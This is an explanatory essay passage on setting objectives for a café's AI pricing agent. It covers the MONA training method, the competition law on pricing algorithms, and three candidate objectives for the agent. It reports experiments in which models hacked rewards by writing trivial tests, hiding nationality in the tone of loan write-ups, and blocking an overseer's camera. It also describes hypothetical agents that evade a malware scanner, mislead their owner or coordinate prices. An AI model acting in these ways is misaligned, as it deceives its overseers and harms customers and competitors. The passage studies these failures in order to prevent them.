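
The band costs little at first. If A alone finds the $1 method while its rivals charge $4, its best price is $3.50, and stopping at $3.60 reduces its profit from $225 a day to $224. If every rival then copies the method and charges $3, A loses $36 a day at $3.60, so somebody has to review the band as the market changes. A ban on contracts longer than 90 days would also stop the agent from committing to the machine that deters a newcomer, even if the owner had never thought of using a machine that way.

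An agent can still influence a decision that is reserved for people. If the only forecast the owner sees is her agent's estimate of what a sixth café would cost her, she may well write the same letter to the council that the agent would have written. She needs another source of advice, or at least to see the assumptions behind the estimate.

### Training on approval

A date in an agent's instructions doesn't change how the agent learned to plan, but its developer can change that in training. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where myopic means short-sighted. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed it in 2025. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an action according to its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA adjusts it according to

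immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives it without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want by combining several actions, none of which would be enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both.

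In one task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write very easy tests and then programs that passed them but failed the researchers' tests. With MONA, it scored lower in training but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The researchers made up data in which nationality always matched the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible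 without using nationality.

The third task was a simple grid game in which the agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected this. Agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera and score twice, but the fully short-sighted agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's judgement less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to perform well, but there was still a planning horizon at which it did the task without cheating.

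Approval protects against these tricks only if it doesn't depend on real outcomes. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals reappeared. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up by the same team, also rules out basing approval on highly accurate forecasts, such as a prediction market's, because the agent could then learn to set up results that people rate highly for the wrong reasons. By the same reasoning, predicted customer lifetime value would be a poor substitute for the owner's judgement.

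An agent trained with MONA earns less of the measured reward, almost by definition. MONA also rules out plans the overseer can't understand, whether they are harmful or brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought it was a blunder until they saw how the game went. In 2025 the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

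MONA also looks better when it is tested with a perfect overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports that ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time in the camera game. With MONA and perfect approval, the agent never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. When Heath used a trained model as the overseer, the agent in the best run never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. That run had about 1,500 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, so the poor result may mostly reflect a lack of training.

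If Café A's agent had learned in this way, whether it learned to lobby would depend on its owner's opinion of the campaign for compostable cups, whatever the campaign might earn. The agent would also have a reason to mislead her about its plans, since her approval is part of its reward. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that a very powerful agent could exploit approval. Most owners will buy an agent that somebody else has trained. Judging its weekly plans before seeing the results is still good practice, but MONA's argument about incentives applies only to training.

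Farquhar and colleagues also describe an agent trained to make a profit by using a computer, which discovers that it can earn money by emailing ransomware. A basic scanner would detect the ransomware. But if the developer also rewarded the agent for passing the scan during ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner missed it. A developer who wants an audit to keep detecting misconduct should therefore be wary of rewarding the agent for passing it.

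### The law on pricing algorithms

Keeping prices within a band doesn't make them legal, because competition law governs how firms set them. California's Assembly Bill 325 (AB 325), in force since 1 January 2026, regulates the "common pricing algorithm". The definition covers any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price (quoted in Division of Petroleum Market Oversight, 2025). It is illegal to use such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It is also illegal for anyone who uses or distributes one to coerce another person into adopting its recommended price.

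*California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the law covers public as well as confidential competitor data. The legislature's analysis states that the law doesn't apply to a firm's own proprietary tools, so Café A could build a tool that reads its rivals' menus. If all five cafés subscribed to one app that did this, the app would meet the law's definition of a common pricing algorithm, and an agreement to follow its prices would be illegal. The outcome is less clear if the cafés used five separate agents that ran on the same language model. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a corporation to $6 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is greater.

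Under the federal Sherman Act, a plaintiff has to show an agreement, and similar prices alone are not enough. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels that had bought the same pricing software, because the software did not share their confidential data. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, revived a similar case against Atlantic City casino-hotels in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). The guests who sued allege, but have not yet proved, that the hotels fed current, non-public prices and occupancy figures into shared software and charged the recommended rate 90% of the time. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals ruling to let such a claim proceed, and Holland & Knight (2026) identify the pooling of confidential data as the emerging dividing line between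 these cases. Some states have gone further for particular markets. Connecticut, for instance, bans software that sets residential rents, as Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut passes state antitrust statute* (2026) explains.

None of these cases involves an agent that wrote to a rival on its own initiative. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepts in *AI and collusion* (2026) that an AI system told to maximise profit might learn to coordinate prices even if nobody intended it to. The main UK prohibition requires an agreement or a "concerted practice" between firms, but the CMA may be able to deal with coordinated prices through a market investigation without proving either.

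The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for anything illegal their agents do, just as they would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. That guidance covers the treatment of customers. The law firm Bristows draws the same conclusion for competition law, and advises firms to set clear boundaries and step in quickly if an agent starts to coordinate prices. The OECD expects agents to make responsibility harder to assign, and raises the possibility that firms could be liable for deploying them negligently. If A's agent and B's agent agree by email to charge $5, both owners should assume they will be held responsible.

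Even the maximum UK fine, 10% of annual turnover, wouldn't deter an agent that treats fines as a cost. A café that sold 200 cups a day at $5 would take in $365,000 a year, so the fine would be at most $36,500, while the agreement would add $73,000 to its annual profit. Owners and managers can also face disqualification or a criminal conviction, and neither appears in the café's accounts. The objective should therefore forbid such agreements outright. The CMA suggests building explicit anti-collusion constraints into pricing systems based on language models and testing how they respond to differently worded prompts.

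### Three objectives for Café A

The table applies these choices to the original town, with 1,000 customers and five cafés charging $4. In every case, the agent is not allowed to discuss prices with rivals.

| | Today's margin | 90-day profit | Three-year market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Maximise today's revenue minus the cost of making the coffee | Maximise profit from 90 days of decisions, counting profit up to day 150 and leftover stock at cost | Average at least 25% of the town's sales during the third year |
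| Actors it depends on | Today's customers, neighbours B and E | Customers, all four rivals, suppliers, staff | The same, plus newcomers, landlords and the planning authority |
| Levers allowed | Prices from $3.60 to $4.40 | The same, plus rotas and a choice of approved suppliers | The same, plus advice on everything else, which the owner decides |
| Likely failure | Overcharging customers who have already arrived | Settling into high prices alongside rivals | Buying share at a loss, or trying to get a rival closed |
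| Sign of it | Margin per cup rises while fewer regulars return | Prices rise together when costs have not | Share holds up while profit falls |

The daily objective fails if customers learn the price only when they reach the counter. Today's price then has no effect on today's sales, so the agent charges $4.40 every day, and would charge far more without the band. The café makes an extra $80 on the first day. Once customers have adjusted, it sells 160 cups a day instead of 200 and makes $16 a day less than before the increase.

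The 90-day objective removes that incentive, but under it A would gain about $12,000 by day 150 if prices were high across the town, even within the band. The ban on discussing prices prevents the easiest way of reaching high prices, but agents can also reach them by watching one another. The owner should therefore compare A's price with its costs and check what happens when a neighbour cuts its price.

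A's profit under the share objective depends on whether rivals have copied its method. While only A can make a cup for $1, it can hold 25% of the market at a price of about $3.31 and earn $178 a day. Once all four rivals have copied the method, A has to charge about $2.31 to hold that share, and it loses $72 a day. Both prices are below the band, so the owner would have to approve them, and she might well do so if she looked only at the share figure. A minimum profit for each quarter would force her to reconsider. Averaging the share over the whole third year also matters. If only the last day counted, the agent could ignore the goal for three years and then get permission for a one-day sale at $3, which would give A 30% of the market at a loss of $100.

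The 90-day objective is the most sensible of the three to give the agent. The owner can keep a three-year target for herself and use it to decide on leases, equipment and expansion.

### If competitors use long-run goals

Firms need long-run goals, but a person can hold them while the agent only advises, as Barak and Edelman proposed. Some may object that such a firm will lose to competitors that give their agents long-run goals, but Café A's owner has to make decisions as large as buying the machine only a few times a year.

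Whether a competitor's long-run agent harms A depends on what the agent does. In the town of 1,450 customers, suppose Café B buys the machine and deters the newcomer. A, next door, then earns about $135 a day, compared with a three-year average of $62 if a newcomer arrives after a year, so A would gain from B's long-run planning. A would lose if B campaigned successfully for a compostable-cup by-law, but giving A's own agent a long-run goal wouldn't reverse that by-law.

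The objection is stronger where long-term commitments come up too often for people to review, or where the best plans are ones that nobody at the firm can understand, like AlphaGo's Move 37. A cautious firm could then lose business to a reckless one, and its restraint would protect hardly anyone. This is the race to the bottom that worries Michael Cohen, and the remedy has to be a rule that binds every competitor. AB 325 is such a rule for shared pricing algorithms, and it applies regardless of how long a firm's goal runs.
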